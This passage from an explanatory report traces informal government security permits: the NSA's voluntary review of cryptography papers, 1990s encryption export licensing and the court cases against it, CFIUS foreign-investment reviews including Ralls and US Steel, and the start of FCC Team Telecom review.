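4. The reader checks that y² = x in the first case, or that y² × v = x in the second.

The second check works because r² × s² × 1/s² = r². An impostor who correctly guesses the reader's reply can prepare an answer to it, but to be ready for both replies he would need s, and computing s from v is as hard as factoring n. He therefore has a one in two chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance of passing 20. The reader receives only random-looking numbers, which would not let it pose as the card.

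The inventors applied for a US patent on July 9, 1986. On January 6, 1987, three days before the six-month limit on the government's review of foreign filings, the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The order required the inventors to warn every American who had seen the work and list every foreigner who had. They had already presented the work at two large conferences in California and at universities in three parts of the world. They had also submitted a paper to a third conference, to be held in New York that May, and Shamir asked the conference's organizers what to do.

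American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, and within two days the government lifted the order. Shamir did not receive official notice for another month and a half. The Defense Department's official reason was that the inventors were not American citizens. Its spokesmen said the Army would not have asked for the order if it had known this, or known that the work was already public. The NSA declined to comment, but Shamir publicly thanked "the NSA guys" for their help behind the scenes.

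Landau concluded that researchers were better off with several agencies reviewing patents than with the NSA alone, because one agency could correct another. That happened here, but it depended on well-connected friends and a reporter, and the inventor of an unknown device would probably have had neither.

### Why the review stayed optional

The most convincing explanation is that the NSA had no ready penalty for an author who ignored the agency. Scientists gave way when officials did have one. In February 1980 the Commerce Department told the organizers of a California conference on computer memory to withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. The sponsoring society's president had hoped to exclude nobody, but he cabled the withdrawals after learning that a violation could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In 1977 the IEEE had faced a similar threat from a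 man with no authority to carry it out, and it had held its symposium anyway.

Under the voluntary scheme, an author could send a paper to the NSA and a journal on the same day and lose no time, so the burden of waiting, c × T in the earlier comparison, was close to zero. The large number of submissions is therefore weak evidence of pressure, because an author could cooperate out of courtesy or patriotism and still publish on schedule.

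The option of publishing abroad probably mattered less than it might seem. Americans took a greater legal risk by sending an unpublished paper to a foreign journal than by publishing it at home, because the export rules exempted publication in the United States. But foreign research did weaken the case for control, since the NSA could not ask every mathematician in the world to withhold their work.

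Public opposition ended individual disputes. It got the secrecy order on Davida's device lifted in eight weeks and the one on Shamir's in two days, and it preceded Adleman's grant. But it could work only when somebody complained. The Bell Labs scientist withdrew his article without complaining publicly, so the NSA got what it wanted.

The State Department's 1980 notice may explain better than Directive 189, the best-known public rule, why the review scheme began as voluntary and stayed so until 1985. The notice told authors in writing that they did not need approval to publish in the United States, whereas Directive 189 came four years after the scheme began and so cannot explain those early years.

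Cryptography was also an unusually easy field to review. In 1982 it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and the NSA understood the subject at least as well as they did. Wallerstein warned that other sciences lacked these advantages, and that officials there would find it much harder to judge how dangerous a single paper was.

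## The 1980s and 1990s: export licences for encryption

Academics could ignore the NSA's voluntary review and still publish, but a software company needed a license to sell encryption abroad, because American export law treated encryption as a weapon. The State Department's munitions list covered tanks, body armor and any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". Exporting such software without a license was a crime. The State Department issued the licenses, and the NSA judged how much harm each export would do to American intelligence.

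Congress had authorized this licensing, so a company that waited for a license was obeying the law. An informal permit developed around the license, as companies negotiated with the NSA before they applied and had to guess how strong a product's encryption could be. This process also affected products sold inside the United States, where no law limited the strength of encryption.

### Two lists

The government kept a second export list at the Commerce Department for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. According to a 1996 National Research Council study, the State Department could take as long as it needed to review products on the munitions list and could refuse a licence on very general grounds. The Commerce Department had 120 days, needed specific grounds to refuse, and reviewed a product only once. A company therefore gained a great deal if officials moved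 its product from the munitions list to the Commerce list.

Until 1983 all encryption products were on the munitions list. Officials then loosened the rules in stages. From 1987 they removed from the list some products that only verified a user's identity or detected tampering, and in 1990 they removed the rest of these. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions. Officials still decided case by case on exports of ordinary software that kept messages secret.

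### From first talks to a license

A company with such a product usually went through four steps:

1. It discussed the design with the NSA, which offered to start early and to sign nondisclosure agreements.
2. It filed a "commodity jurisdiction" request, which asked the State Department to decide which list covered the product.
3. The NSA examined the product and advised on the risk. The State Department could also object on foreign policy grounds.
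4. If the product moved to the Commerce list, the company could sell it abroad with few further checks. If it stayed on the munitions list, the company needed a State Department license, either for a particular buyer or for an approved distribution plan.

Most of the bargaining took place in the first step, before a company formally applied. The NSA told the committee that it decided formal applications within a few weeks, but it counted only from the application's arrival, when the company had already agreed to whatever changes the NSA wanted. Officials also said they approved nearly all applications, while companies said they had not applied because the NSA had told them in preliminary talks that they would fail. Both statements can be true, because the refusal statistics left out companies that were discouraged from applying. Those companies also had no decision to appeal.

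The NSA generally would not promise a license for a product that did not exist yet. The committee thought this reasonable, since the strength of encryption depends on how engineers build it, but it meant a company had to pay for development before it knew whether it could export the product. Even the NSA's agreement might not be enough. The State Department delayed one American bank's request to send encryption to its branch in China because of that country's human rights record, and a Swiss firm won the contract.

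Officials also controlled products that contained no encryption but had a "socket" into which customers could plug their own. The regulations did not mention such products explicitly. Companies knew of the practice and generally did not challenge it.

### The 40-bit arrangement

On July 17, 1992, the first Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) described it as loosening rules that had effectively prohibited American companies from exporting cryptography. This overstates the earlier ban, because there had been exceptions since 1983, but the agreement did give mass-market software its first predictable route abroad.

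A program qualified for the Commerce list if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key, and if users could not alter the encryption. The State Department then sent the applicant test data and a key. If the applicant returned the correct encrypted result, the product moved to the Commerce list automatically.

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used American cipher, had a 56-bit key with 2⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many.

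An eavesdropper who has no better method can try every key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. That machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. It would have needed 65,536 times as long, or about 2,700 years, to try every 56-bit key. A government that bought a thousand such machines for $83 million could try them all in less than three years.

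The State Department printed the detailed conditions for 40-bit products in the October 1992 issue of its newsletter *Defense Trade News* instead of the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, and could change them without asking for public comment. Companies therefore knew that 40 bits would pass, but not why, or how many more bits might pass in a particular case. The committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure but found none, and thought the figure was most likely a political compromise.

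Officials usually allowed stronger encryption for foreign offices of American companies and for banks' internal messages, but this practice was not in any regulation. Government contacts told one company that its application for such use would get "rubber-stamp" approval, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

### Weaker products at home

American software companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version with stronger encryption for Americans cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. Many companies therefore sold everyone the version they could export.

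The boxed version of Netscape's web browser, sold in the United States and Canada, could use 128-bit keys, while the internet version, which foreigners could also download, was limited to 40 bits. More Americans used the internet version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped its Windows NT 4 operating system worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it, but the committee expected that many would not.

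The committee concluded that export controls had weakened the security of many general-purpose products sold in the United States. The FBI told it that the controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption there. Americans could still buy strong encryption as a separate product, but most people use whatever security comes with their software, so the controls worked mainly by making strong encryption less convenient to get.

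Some companies went further than the rules required. Kerberos, a system for verifying users' identities, fell into an exempt category, but it could also encrypt messages. Most of the sites that distributed it therefore removed all the encryption code, including the part that verified identities. As far as the committee knew, nobody had obtained a formal decision on whether a version without message encryption would qualify for the exemption. Another company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including exempt ones, because it expected hurdles.

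### What the committee heard from companies

Almost every industry representative who gave evidence to the committee called the process unpredictable. When the reasons for a refusal were classified, the law forbade officials from explaining them to a company without clearance. No independent body heard appeals. Small companies had the most difficulty because they had no lawyers who knew the system and no contacts in the government. Officials had trouble changing even rules that everyone disliked, and took two years to finish a simple exemption for Americans who carried encryption abroad on their own computers.

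Several companies spoke to the committee only on condition of confidentiality because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next license application or their chances of winning defense contracts. The NSA described its relations with companies as fairly harmonious. A few firms said they were comfortable with the system, and the committee did not survey the whole industry, but it warned against reading the lack of public protest as support.

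The committee could not reliably estimate the economic cost of the controls. Its estimates of the affected market ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Companies often had no evidence of a lost sale, because a foreign customer who expected a long wait for a license might never contact an American supplier.

### The intelligence the government stood to lose

The government mainly argued that encryption would hide foreign communications that the United States needed to read. William Lowell, who ran the State Department's munitions licensing office, said that it could conceal military messages and those of terrorists and drug smugglers. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access but wanted to delay the loss. The committee identified a second purpose, which was to give the government "a tool for monitoring and influencing the commercial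 development of cryptography".

The committee found that the controls had significantly slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the controls had clearly limited their encryption exports, and few foreign companies had built encryption into general-purpose software. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. But many of the foreign ones were separate security programs, and the committee found serious weaknesses in those whose brochures and manuals it examined, including a British product that accepted a one-character key.

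This case had two weaknesses. Major powers built their own encryption, so the controls could not keep it from the most capable targets. Few Americans used encryption even though they could buy it freely, so export controls could not fully explain why foreigners did not use it. The committee's evidence also concerned software sales, not intercepted messages, so it supports the claim of delay better than any estimate of the intelligence gained. The committee also warned that if foreign companies replaced American ones, the NSA would lose the detailed knowledge of products that it acquired through licensing.

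In Philip Zimmermann's case, officials used the law for a purpose it did not mention. His free program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) spread around the world after someone else posted it on the internet. In 1993 he learned that he was the target of a criminal investigation, which the Justice Department closed in January 1996 without charges. The committee observed that two copies abroad would not have threatened national security, but 20 million might. The export rules did not refer to the number of users, so the government relied on their broad definition of encryption.

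### Three lawsuits over computer code

In 1989 Congress barred courts from reviewing the State Department's designation of an item as a munition. Philip Karn, an engineer, tested that bar with *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that contained source code, the human-readable form of a program. In March 1994 the State Department told Karn that he could export the book, but it then ruled that a diskette containing the same code was a munition. He appealed twice within the department and received his final refusal in June 1995.

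In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. Karn had argued that Congress shielded only the list itself from court review, so a court could still decide whether his diskette belonged on it. Richey replied that this would let every disappointed exporter sue. He did consider Karn's constitutional claims and assumed that the First Amendment protected the code, but he held that the government was regulating what the diskette could do, not the ideas on it. He refused to second-guess the President's judgment that exports were harmful, even if the same code was on the internet. He also found it rational to treat the book differently, since anyone who wanted to use its code would first have to type or scan it.

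Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a hash function into a cipher. The export rules controlled ciphers but not hash functions, which reduce a message to a short fingerprint, and Bernstein wanted to show that this distinction was absurd. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his paper, his source code or even his instructions in English. After he sued, it said the paper was exempt. In 1980 the department had assured academics that they could publish in the United States without approval, but the government now treated posting code on the internet as an export unless the author kept foreigners from accessing it.

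In August 1997 Judge Marilyn Patel barred the government from enforcing the rules against Snuffle, but she suspended her order the next month while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The government argued that source code was a tool because it could direct a computer. The majority replied that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it, and that cryptographers used it to explain ideas as economists use graphs. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, accepted that source code could express ideas but did not think people used it that way often enough for Bernstein to challenge the whole licensing system.

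The majority then applied *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court's film censorship case, which requires a short, fixed time limit and prompt access to a judge. By then the Commerce Department had taken over most encryption licensing. It had 90 days to decide an application or send it to the President, who had no deadline. Officials had to decide internal appeals only "within a reasonable time", and courts could not review the result. Officials could refuse any export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the judges called "little better than no constraint at all". The majority also cited the National Research Council's evidence that companies were afraid to complain.

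Less than five months later, on September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced that it would relax the rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him in 1997 that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but would need one for an electronic version that contained controlled code. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, and that national security could outweigh that protection only if the government showed that the harm was real. The judges sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had changed three months earlier.

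By April 2000, no appeals court ruling against the licensing system was in force. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure for reform, but companies had been asking for it for years, and the timing of the White House announcement does not prove that the court rulings prompted it.

### How the government repaired the system

The first change came in 1996, when President Clinton moved all encryption except military products to the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), officials could clear 40-bit mass-market software in 7 days and some other software in 15. The 1989 ban on court review also no longer applied to the transferred products. In January 1997 an appeals court sent Karn's case back for a judge to reconsider, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Karn v. United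 States Department of State*. The government argued that courts still could not review the decision.

In other respects the 1996 rule made the informal bargain official. A company could export 56-bit products for two years only if it promised to develop or promote "key recovery", which would let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's knowledge. To renew the permission every six months, it had to submit a business plan and meet the plan's milestones. The President also declared that companies could not cite the availability of similar foreign products to justify exports, and that courts could not examine the question because it involved classified information. The Justice Department joined the review. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* argued that the arrangement gave the FBI and the NSA an effective veto.

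A later policy dropped the key-recovery plans and allowed 56-bit exports to most countries after one technical review, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. Companies could then sell existing products without making promises about future ones.

The biggest change came in January 2000, with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). A company could now export encryption of any strength to private customers after a single technical review. If it heard nothing within 30 days of filing a complete request, it could go ahead, just as inventors could already file patents abroad after six months of silence. The bureau said the review was meant to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". It also published the criteria for retail products, which companies could sell even to most foreign governments, and gave companies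 a way to appeal a classification. Authors could post publicly available source code without review if they sent the government a copy or its internet address.

Under the rule, the bureau could suspend the 30-day clock if a company had not supplied requested information, or if the review was not "proceeding in an appropriate fashion". Companies still needed a license to sell non-retail products to foreign governments, and exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained off limits. The bureau issued the rule without the usual advance notice, under the exemption for military and foreign affairs functions, but invited comments afterwards.

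In June 2010 the bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removed the 30-day wait for most products. Companies now classify these products themselves under published criteria, and some must send BIS a yearly report. In 2021 BIS ended the reports for most mass-market products and the notices for most public source code. BIS review and the 30-day wait still apply to more sensitive items, such as high-capacity network equipment, encryption chips and ciphers that do not follow a public standard. Some sales to foreign governments require a license. BIS also kept the power to tell a single company by private letter that it needs a license, a power it used for AI chips starting in 2022.

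## 1988 to today: security reviews of foreign investment (CFIUS)

In the 1990s, an exporter of strong encryption needed a license before selling abroad. A foreign company can usually buy an American one without a license and without telling the government. In a sensitive industry, however, the buyer's lawyers will normally first submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury Department chairs. The buyer then waits for the committee to clear the deal, sometimes for half a year or longer.

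### From monitoring to blocking

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975 to monitor foreign investment, when oil-exporting countries had a great deal of money to spend abroad. The committee could study a purchase but could not stop it. In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu offered to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chip maker. Officials objected and Fujitsu gave up, although no law clearly allowed the government to block the sale. Congress passed such a law in August 1988, the Exon-Florio amendment, named after Senator James Exon and Representative James Florio.

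The amendment let the president suspend or prohibit any merger or takeover that could give a foreign person control of an American business. He first had to find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and conclude that other laws gave him no adequate way to prevent it. The version in the U.S. Code (2006) gave him, or officials he chose, 30 days after a written notice to decide whether to investigate, and another 45 days to finish the investigation. Presidents gave the job to Ford's committee. The amendment did not require companies to send the notice.

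### Why companies file anyway

A buyer that does not file risks a forced sale for as long as it owns the business, because the committee's power to call in an unreviewed deal never expires, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted in *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, bought the video app Musical.ly without filing first and merged it into TikTok. In August 2020, almost three years after the purchase, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell Musical.ly. Another Chinese company, Suirui, also bought Jupiter Systems, a maker of display equipment, without filing first. Trump ordered Suirui to sell it in July 2025, after five years of ownership.

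A cleared deal gets a safe harbor, a promise that the government will not review it again. Under the current statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the committee can reopen a cleared deal only if a company gave it materially false or incomplete information, or seriously violated a security agreement and no other remedy would do. A buyer that files waits some weeks but removes the risk of a later review, which would otherwise last indefinitely.

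The earlier comparison between the cost of waiting and the risk of skipping a review also applies to foreign investment. Suppose a foreign company pays $200 million for an American manufacturer and would lose $80 million if the president later forced a quick sale. If each day of delay costs the company $50,000, a 30-day review costs $1.5 million, so filing is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of a forced sale by more than about 1.9 percentage points. For a 90-day review, the threshold is about 5.6 points.

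Most foreign buyers take little risk by not filing. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential deals that nobody had filed. It looked into 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine, according to its August 2026 annual report. A foreign company that buys a chain of bakeries can reasonably choose not to file. The risk is far higher for a company that buys a chip designer or land beside a naval base, and voluntary filing became routine for such buyers.

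Merger agreements often reinforce the habit of seeking the committee's clearance by making it a condition of closing, so either side can walk away without it. Companies therefore bind each other to the review even when the law leaves it optional.

### What Congress added in 2007 and 2018

In 2006 the committee cleared Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to buy a British company that ran terminals at several American ports. Many members of Congress objected, and Dubai Ports World agreed to sell the American terminals despite the clearance. Some of the bills that followed would have barred or sharply reduced foreign operation of American ports, and one would have replaced the committee with a new one under the Secretary of Homeland Security (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

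Congress chose a milder reform, the Foreign Investment and National Security Act, which the House passed 423 to 0 and President George W. Bush signed in July 2007. The act established the committee in statute and required a full investigation of most purchases by foreign governments. It also required senior officials to sign a certification to Congress that a cleared deal left no unresolved security concerns. This made the committee more accountable, but it also gave each signatory a personal reason to ask for one more condition before signing.

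By 2018 U.S. lawmakers were worried that foreign investors, especially Chinese ones, could learn about a technology without buying control of the company. The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* extended the committee's reach to some minority investments and to real estate near ports and military sites. It lengthened the first stage of review from 30 days to 45 and let the committee suspend a deal while reviewing it. It also created the declaration, a short form that should generally be no longer than five pages.

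The 2018 law made some filings mandatory for the first time. Companies must file when an investor with substantial foreign government ownership acquires a substantial interest in an American business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. They must also file for certain investments in makers of critical technologies, a category that includes everything on the munitions list that once covered encryption. The committee can fine companies that fail to file. Companies said that 51 of the 140 declarations (short-form filings) the committee assessed in 2025 were mandatory, so nearly two-thirds were voluntary.

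Even for these deals, Congress required a filing but not approval. Under the regulations, the companies must file at least 30 days before closing, but they do not need clearance to close. A company that waits for the committee's answer after those 30 days is usually protecting itself against a later order, as a voluntary filer does.

### A deal's path through the committee

A European company that wants to buy an American maker of radar components can send the committee a declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days. The committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start its own review, or tell the companies that it cannot reach a conclusion. In the last case, the companies can close the deal, but without a safe harbor from later review. The committee gave that answer to 32 of 94 declarations in 2019 but to only 11 of 140 in 2025, when it cleared 92.

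For radar parts, the companies would probably file a full notice after showing the committee a draft. In 2025, officials took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on drafts and 3.44 to accept formal notices. The statute sets a limit of ten business days, but only if the companies concede that the committee has jurisdiction.

Once the committee accepts the notice, it has 45 days to review the deal. Within the first 30 days, the Director of National Intelligence must supply an analysis of any threat from the deal. The director has no vote on the committee and no role in its policy, which helps keep the intelligence separate from the decision. The committee then weighs whether the buyer has the intent and ability to do harm, how vulnerable the American business is, and how much damage would follow. The companies do not see the classified parts of this work.

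If the committee still has concerns, it can investigate for up to 45 more days, plus another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. During this time, one or more agencies negotiate a mitigation agreement, a set of conditions that the companies accept in return for clearance. If no conditions resolve its concerns, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

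Officials nearly always meet these time limits. But a foreign buyer cannot treat the committee's silence as consent, whereas inventors can under the six-month patent rule and exporters could under the 30-day encryption rule. The buyer gets its safe harbor only when the committee writes to say that it has finished or the president announces that he will not act. The median review that went to an investigation in 2025 ended on day 91, so officials tended to use all the time they had.

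### How refiling restarts the clock

If the radar companies file on March 1 and haven't agreed on conditions by late May, the committee is out of time. It can send the deal to the president, which the companies rarely want, or the companies can ask to withdraw their notice and file a new one. If the committee approves the withdrawal and accepts the new notice, it gets another 45 days for review and 45 for investigation. The companies may then wait until late August, and nothing in the statute prevents them from withdrawing and refiling again.

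Formally, the companies themselves ask to withdraw and refile. Sometimes they need the time because their deal has changed or they are still weighing the committee's terms. But the committee doesn't have to ask for an extension when the companies know that the alternative is a public decision by the president. Congress recognized this danger for mandatory declarations and forbade the committee to request or recommend that companies withdraw and refile them, except to correct mistakes. It did not extend this ban to the longer notices, where most of the difficult bargaining takes place.

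In 2025 companies withdrew 61 of 207 notices and refiled 51 of those, usually after the committee had told them that the deal posed a security risk and they wanted more time to consider its terms. Chinese investors filed the most notices, 33, but when the committee counted each deal once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked highest. This suggests many of the Chinese notices were repeat filings.

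The statutory deadlines also pause when Congress fails to fund an agency on the committee. This happened three times between October 2025 and April 2026, for more than 120 days in total. The longest pause came from a funding gap in parts of one department, Homeland Security. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), thought the autumn shutdown had probably increased refilings and extensions. If so, the 2025 figures overstate how much of the delay came from security concerns.

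### Nine presidential decisions in ten years

The committee's published count covers full notices. Each refiling counts as a new notice.

| Year | Notices | Investigations | Withdrawals | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 27 | 1 |
| 2017 | 237 | 172 | 74 | 1 |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 66 | 1 |
| 2019 | 231 | 113 | 30 | 1 |
| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 29 | 1 |
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 74 | 0 |
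| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 88 | 0 |
| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 61 | 2 |
| Total | 2,263 | 1,261 | 555 | 9 |

Presidents decided about one notice in 250. That figure understates the committee's influence, because a company that expects to lose has good reason to withdraw before the president acts. In 2025 companies abandoned seven deals because the committee saw no way to remove the risk or because they would not accept its terms. They abandoned another three for commercial reasons. Security concerns therefore ended more than three times as many deals in private as the president ended in public. Nobody can count the deals that buyers dropped before filing or never proposed because a lawyer advised against them.

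The committee also changes some deals that go ahead. It attached conditions to 25 notices from 2025, about 12%, and 15 of those were deals it cleared under a mitigation agreement or order. At the end of the year it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, some many years old. Companies that break them can be fined. *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists five civil penalties and 79 site visits in 2024. Officials made 40 visits in 2025.

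Some of these conditions create further permits. The committee's examples for 2025 include requirements that a company get government approval before its foreign owner increases its stake, and that it notify officials and receive no objection before moving its data. Others limit which vendors it can use or require approval before foreign nationals visit. A single review can therefore lead to years of smaller requests. These permissions are at least formal, because they rest on a signed document that both sides can read. But the document isn't public, so the next buyer can't use it to learn what the committee is likely to demand.

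### Ralls and the right to an answer

In 2012, Ralls Corporation, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies that planned to build wind farms in north-central Oregon, on a site near a Navy installation. Ralls did not file with the committee in advance. The committee stopped construction and restricted access to the land, and that September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The government did not tell Ralls what evidence it had. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* that the government typically shared nothing about the basis for its decisions, classified or unclassified.

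Ralls sued. The statute says that courts may not review the president's decision to block a deal, but a federal appeals court held in July 2014 that it could still examine the procedure he had used. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the judges reasoned that Ralls owned the companies under state law, and that the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without due process. Before the government could do so, it had to give Ralls at least three things:

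1. notice of the official action,
2. access to the unclassified evidence behind it,
3. a chance to rebut that evidence.

The government did not have to disclose anything classified. It argued that Ralls had given up its rights by not seeking approval first. The judges rejected this argument because the regulations let a buyer file before a purchase, after it or not at all.

Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, called the Ralls opinion a surprise and the first by a federal court on what due process requires of the committee. The judges sent the case back so that Ralls could see the evidence and respond, and the case settled in 2015. In 2018 Congress gave the same appeals court sole jurisdiction over challenges to the committee and let its judges read classified evidence in private.

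The ruling gives a company a way to contest a formal order, but it helps much less with the seven deals abandoned in 2025. A buyer that withdraws after a private warning has no order to contest, and if the important evidence is classified, the unclassified file may contain little of use. The reasoning also depends on the buyer already owning the property, so it is strongest for a company that, like Ralls, completed its purchase without waiting for the review.

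### The golden share in US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel, and the companies filed with the committee. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review a few months later, and on June 13 he issued an order that would lift the ban if the companies signed a security agreement with the government (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, 2025). The companies completed the deal on June 18.

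Nippon had already made several promises to win approval, including a board with an American majority, American managers, no layoffs or plant closings as a result of the purchase, and no imports of steel slabs to compete with the blast furnaces in Pennsylvania and Indiana (Fortune, 2025). The government also received a "golden share", a single share that lets the president appoint a director and gives him a say in decisions that affect domestic steel production and competition with foreign producers (Associated Press, *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have*, 2025). Argus Media counted ten limits on the company, some of them on pay and operations, and put the price at $14.1 billion (*Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase*, 2025). The companies described the main terms publicly but did not release the full security agreement when the deal closed.

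David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment section, told S&P Global that it is "not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews". But the statute offers some support for the conditions, because it lets the president consider domestic production for defense. A foreign owner might close American furnaces if it could make steel more cheaply in its own country, and a promise to keep them running addresses that risk directly.

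The golden share is harder to justify on those grounds. The statute allows conditions that reduce a security risk the deal itself creates, and control over pay has only a loose connection to any risk from a Japanese owner. Trump or his nominee holds the share's powers while he is president, but under any other president they pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, as PublicSource reported from the companies' securities filings. Any security risk from Nippon would be the same whoever is president, so it cannot explain this difference.

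No court has decided whether the committee may demand such a share. Nippon accepted the terms, and if the president had refused to lift his ban, judges could have reviewed only the procedure. The practical limit was therefore how much Nippon would concede before walking away, and it was willing to concede a great deal for a $14.1 billion company it had pursued for 18 months.

### The argument over conditions

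The committee's defenders can point to a good record on speed and restraint. In 2025 it cleared 67% of all deals within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when the clock was stopped. The threats are also real. American intelligence agencies consider foreign governments extremely likely to use a range of methods to obtain critical technology, which can include buying a company. Secrecy also protects the companies. By law the committee must keep their filings confidential, usually including the fact that they have filed, so a failed negotiation doesn't have to damage a buyer's reputation or reveal a seller's trade secrets.

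Critics object mainly to the conditions. An agreement with no end date can burden a company long after the technology it protects has become ordinary. The statute tells officials to review old agreements and end those they no longer need, but it sets no deadline. Two cases suggest that politics can also decide the outcome. Dubai Ports World had satisfied the committee but still had to sell its American terminals. The government judged the US Steel deal a threat to national security in January and acceptable in June, after a change of president and new terms. Because the evidence and most agreements are secret, outsiders cannot reliably tell a security judgment from a political one.

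The White House adopted part of this criticism in February 2025. Trump's America First Investment Policy said the government would stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries. Agreements in general were to consist of concrete steps that a company could finish by a set date. The policy also promised a faster route for investors from allied countries.

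The results so far are mixed. In 2025 the committee ended 23 sets of conditions and cleared 15 deals with new ones. But Kirkland & Ellis (2026) noted that 12% of notices had conditions for a second year, while abandoned deals became more common. A ban on long agreements for Chinese buyers may turn some conditional clearances into refusals, though a refusal would at least be clearer than a perpetual agreement. Four months after the new policy favored tasks with an end date, the government took a share in US Steel that has no end date.

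In 2025 the Treasury Department launched a pilot of a faster route, the Known Investor program, in which frequent buyers give the committee detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to propose. An official said the full version should start in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). The program could shorten reviews for companies the committee already understands. It could also create a new informal permit, if American sellers come to prefer buyers on the Treasury's list and to suspect that investors who have not volunteered for vetting have something to hide.

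## The 1990s to 2020: telecom licences and satellite imaging

A foreign company can legally buy most American businesses without waiting for CFIUS, but it needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry international calls and data to or from the United States. Anyone operating a private imaging satellite from the United States needs a license from the Commerce Department. Congress required both licenses by law, but security agencies acquired an unwritten veto over them because the licensing offices would not act until those agencies were satisfied. In 2020 the government gave both vetoes written rules, with very different results.

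### The recommendation that the FCC waited for

In 1997, as it opened the American market to more foreign carriers, the FCC said it would weigh national security, law enforcement, foreign policy and trade when deciding whether a licence served the public interest. It began sending applications to other agencies for comment if a foreign investor held 10% or more of the applicant. The Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments handled the security questions and became known as Team Telecom. No statute created the group or required the FCC to wait for its answer, and the group had no deadline.

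The FCC (2020) described the routine in the order that reformed it. Team Telecom sent the applicant questions about its owners, officers, business plans and network. The applicant replied directly to the agencies, without involving FCC staff. If the agencies had concerns, they negotiated either a letter of assurances, which only the applicant signed, or a national security agreement, which both sides signed. They then told the FCC that they had no comment, or that they had no objection if the FCC made those promises a condition of the license. A company that broke a promise could lose its license without any further action by the FCC.

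The FCC had the legal authority to decide each application and deferred to the agencies' expertise, but in practice it held applications until they replied. A company that wanted a license therefore had to satisfy reviewers whose standard it could not read. Some of the bargaining achieved little, because the agencies often asked carriers to promise to obey the federal wiretapping law, which already bound them. Each carrier negotiated that promise separately.

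### Seven years for China Mobile

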